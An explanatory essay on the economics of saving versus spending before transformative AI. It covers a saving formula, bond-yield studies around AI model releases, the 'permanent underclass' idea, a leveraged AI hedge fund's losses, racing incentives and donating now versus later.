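$$\text{value of saving} = p \times G \times \left(\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

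Here $p$ is the chance that she is alive and somebody honours her claim, $G$ is the factor by which her investment has grown, and $c_2/c_1$ is the ratio of her consumption then to her consumption now. $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as she consumes more. Saving is worthwhile if the expression is greater than 1.

Suppose the chance is 0.3, the investment grows a hundredfold and her consumption rises a thousandfold.

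| $\gamma$ | What an extra dollar is worth to her once she is a thousand times richer | What saving a dollar is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $30 |
| 0.5 | 3 cents | 95 cents |
| 1 | 0.1 cents | 3 cents |
| 2 | 0.0001 cents | 0.003 cents |

If $\gamma$ is 1, the logarithmic case, investing the $10,000 does her as much good as spending $300 today. If she were certain her shares were safe, that would rise only to $1,000. Investing is the better choice only if $p \times G$ exceeds $c_2/c_1$, so her investment has to grow faster than her standard of living, by enough to offset the risk of losing it. That is most likely if courts still protect property but nobody shares much with people who have none. A generous government would make her savings less useful because she would be comfortable without them.

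The risk of extinction counts against saving, because savings are worthless if everyone dies, while a holiday taken beforehand has still been enjoyed. Some people would leave extinction out of the decision because savings can't help there. That reasoning works for a losing card player, who can play as though he will draw the one card that could save him because he would lose without it anyway. But people who save give up things they could have enjoyed even if extinction followed.

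### Comfort, causes and lost jobs

For most personal comforts, $\gamma$ is probably 1 or more. Somebody who wants a pleasant house, good health and time with friends has little reason to save much for after the transition, because she will either have these things anyway or be unable to buy them.

A donor like Trammell's utilitarian, who wants to create as many happy beings as possible, might have a $\gamma$ close to 0, so saving could be worth thirty times as much as spending. But the relevant consumption is all spending on the cause, including other donors'. If many other rich people will want to fund the same cause, its best opportunities may already be funded, even if it can absorb a lot of money.

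The risk of losing a job changes the answer for the person seeking comfort, because wages could disappear years before abundance arrives. Suppose the surgeon sees a 20 percent chance that AI takes her job and leaves her living on a quarter of what she spends now. Her investments have only doubled by then, but she is 90 percent sure of being able to use them. With $\gamma$ at 1, a dollar saved is worth $0.9 \times 2 \times 4$, or 7.2, in that future. Multiplying by the 20 percent chance gives 1.44, which is more than the 1 she gets from spending the dollar now, so she should save.

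Each dollar she saves reduces the benefit of saving another. On these figures, she should stop saving once losing her job would cut her spending to about 36 percent of its present level, or about 60 percent if $\gamma$ is 2. A high $\gamma$ is therefore a reason to save more against unemployment and less for a future of abundance. Shares in AI companies could be useful insurance because they might do well in the same future in which she loses her job, but they could also crash while she is still looking for work.

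### What interest rates show

Investors face the same choice, and their decisions affect interest rates. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them more. Setting the formula equal to 1 and applying it to a single year gives roughly

$$r \approx \gamma g + \delta$$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe. (Economists usually add a term for impatience.) If $\gamma$ is 1 and people came to expect growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the rate should rise by about 8 percentage points. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction should add another 3.

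In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to 30- to 50-year real interest rates, which were low. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.) They argued that markets weren't expecting AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction within 30 years. They concluded that either such AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

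Interest rates have risen since the pandemic, and some economists attribute the rise to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested this with daily estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day windows around AI news, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

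Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found rates moving in the same surprising direction. The latest version, from July 2026, examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Bets that AI news would push rates up would typically have lost money.

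To see whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after allowing for the number of bonds they tested, chance would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, which is much less convincing. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and they didn't rise around the other 13.

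So investors seem to react to AI, but it's hard to say what they believe. In a simple model where everyone shares the same fortunes, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 points, which seems far too pessimistic for a period of such enthusiasm about AI. The falls could also mean that investors had come to see extinction, or an age of unlimited plenty, as less likely, but that too would require a very large change in their beliefs.

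A more plausible explanation is that investors expect growth but doubt that everyone will share in it. In Maresca's model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value. They then save for the same reason a surgeon worried about her job does. Another possible explanation is that AI enriches people who already save much of their income.

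*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests instead that good AI news makes the government's debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against an American default should fall around releases too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

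*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed ones. Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains more widely, but that is a lot to infer from a handful of releases.

The original argument also assumes that growth means more of the same goods. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth "is not really one thing". If the future brings wonderful new products, an extra dollar might still be valuable to someone very rich. People would then have a reason to save, and rapid growth needn't raise interest rates much.

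Bond yields reflect beliefs about growth, jobs, inflation, government debt and disaster all at once, so low interest rates are weak evidence that investors expect nothing dramatic from AI. They are even weaker evidence about whether anybody will honour shareholders' claims after the transition.

### The "permanent underclass"

In 2025 and 2026, people in Silicon Valley began telling each other that they had only a few years to escape the permanent underclass. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander traces the idea to several essays, including Laine's and Trammell and Patel's. It appeals to well-off people who worry that only future oligarchs will have a good time, and he points out that poor people aren't the ones spreading it.

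Laine later wrote that he hadn't wanted readers to go to AI companies or trading firms to accumulate capital, and he endorsed Alexander's plea not to waste these years trying to escape the underclass.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known person reported to be saving for the far future. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that he had talked about this for years at San Francisco dinner parties. He apparently promised a galaxy to his wife, Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

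The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so $1 million is about two billionths of it. If about ten billion galaxies are within reach and people divided them in proportion to wealth, someone with $1 million would get about 20. But it is doubtful that people would divide them that way.

Aschenbrenner also argued that in the years before that, people who moved early could capture the biggest economic windfall of the century (Fortune, 2025). His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, grew to $45 billion by betting on companies that supply AI with memory chips and data centres. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

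A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses everything if its shares fall by 25 percent. In July 2026, memory-chip shares fell by about 30 percent. Aschenbrenner's lenders demanded more collateral, and he sold most of his publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10 percent below their market value. His fund survived with $10 billion. It had lost 67 percent in a month but was still up 80 percent for the year, so a dollar invested in January must have been worth about $5.45 just before the crash.

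### Recklessness and racing

Critics of the underclass idea worry that people who think this is their last chance to get rich will take more risks. The saving formula gives one reason to expect this. Someone whose $\gamma$ is 0 cares only about their average wealth across possible outcomes, so they would accept a large chance of ruin for a small chance of a large enough fortune.

People with ordinary tastes could also become reckless if they believed in a sharp line between the underclass and everybody else. Suppose someone has $200,000 and thinks she needs $1 million to be safe forever. She is offered a bet with a 15 percent chance of multiplying her money by five and an 85 percent chance of losing it all. On average she would lose a quarter of her money, but she would still take the bet if she thought keeping $200,000 was no better than having nothing.

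The effect on people who build AI could be more dangerous. Suppose a founder could delay a new system by a year, which would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10 percent to 5 percent but also cut his company's chance of winning the race from 50 percent to 30 percent. He would wait if winning and losing were equally good for him, but he would rush ahead if winning were worth more than about 1.3 times as much to him as losing. A belief that the winners' lead will last forever could easily lead him to rush, and a credible promise that the losers will also live well could persuade him to wait.

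Savers could end up competing with one another. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect to receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrives, so each tries to become richer than the others before then. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Every household gives up some consumption, but they can't all increase their share.

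That result has the opposite sign from his 2026 model, and actual yields have tended to fall on AI news, so bond prices are little evidence that such a race has begun. Aschenbrenner's fund is only one example, and investors were ruining themselves with borrowed money long before anyone saw AI as a last chance to build wealth. AI companies also have ordinary reasons to race, such as customers and prestige. Belief in a last chance plausibly makes this behavior worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

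### Influence now or wealth later

Alexander tells people who fear falling into the underclass that the last years in which they could get rich are also the last in which they could change the world. He argues that anyone able to change the world could find somebody willing to pay them to do it, or not to do it, so if the chance to make a fortune disappears, the chance to make a difference must disappear too. He would rather people used the chance to make a difference, and expects later generations to remember them for trying.

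A donor who cares about everyone equally probably does more good by giving her money away now than by saving it. Suppose she has $1 million and her fortune grows as fast as everybody else's. If she has a 30 percent chance of keeping it, she can expect to control 0.6 billionths of the future's resources. Now suppose that $10 billion of well-spent money could reduce the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. Her $1 million would then reduce that risk by one in a million, and the expected gain would be about 1,700 times the share she could expect to control by saving. The $10 billion is only a guess, but she should still give now even if the true cost is a hundred times higher.

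The comparison changes if she has unusual aims, because the future she helped to save would mostly belong to other people. If she thought they would use their resources only a thousandth as well as she would, the advantage of donating would shrink from 1,700 to 1.7. She might then prefer to save her money, particularly if she doubted that her donation would do much good.

Alexander also tells people that they needn't fear falling into the underclass, because even an oligarch's charity would leave them rich. A reader of Laine's essay was uncomfortable relying on this, since generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, and superintelligence might change culture unpredictably. Laine answers that people should secure good treatment while governments and companies still need them. A law that gave everyone part of the profits from AI would protect both the surgeon and her neighbour,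 even if the surgeon had bought the wrong shares.

But her own vote or donation would hardly change the chance of such a law passing, and she would benefit from the law whether or not she had helped. If she cared only about her own comfort, she would leave the campaigning to others, keep enough savings to get through a few years without work, and take the holiday.
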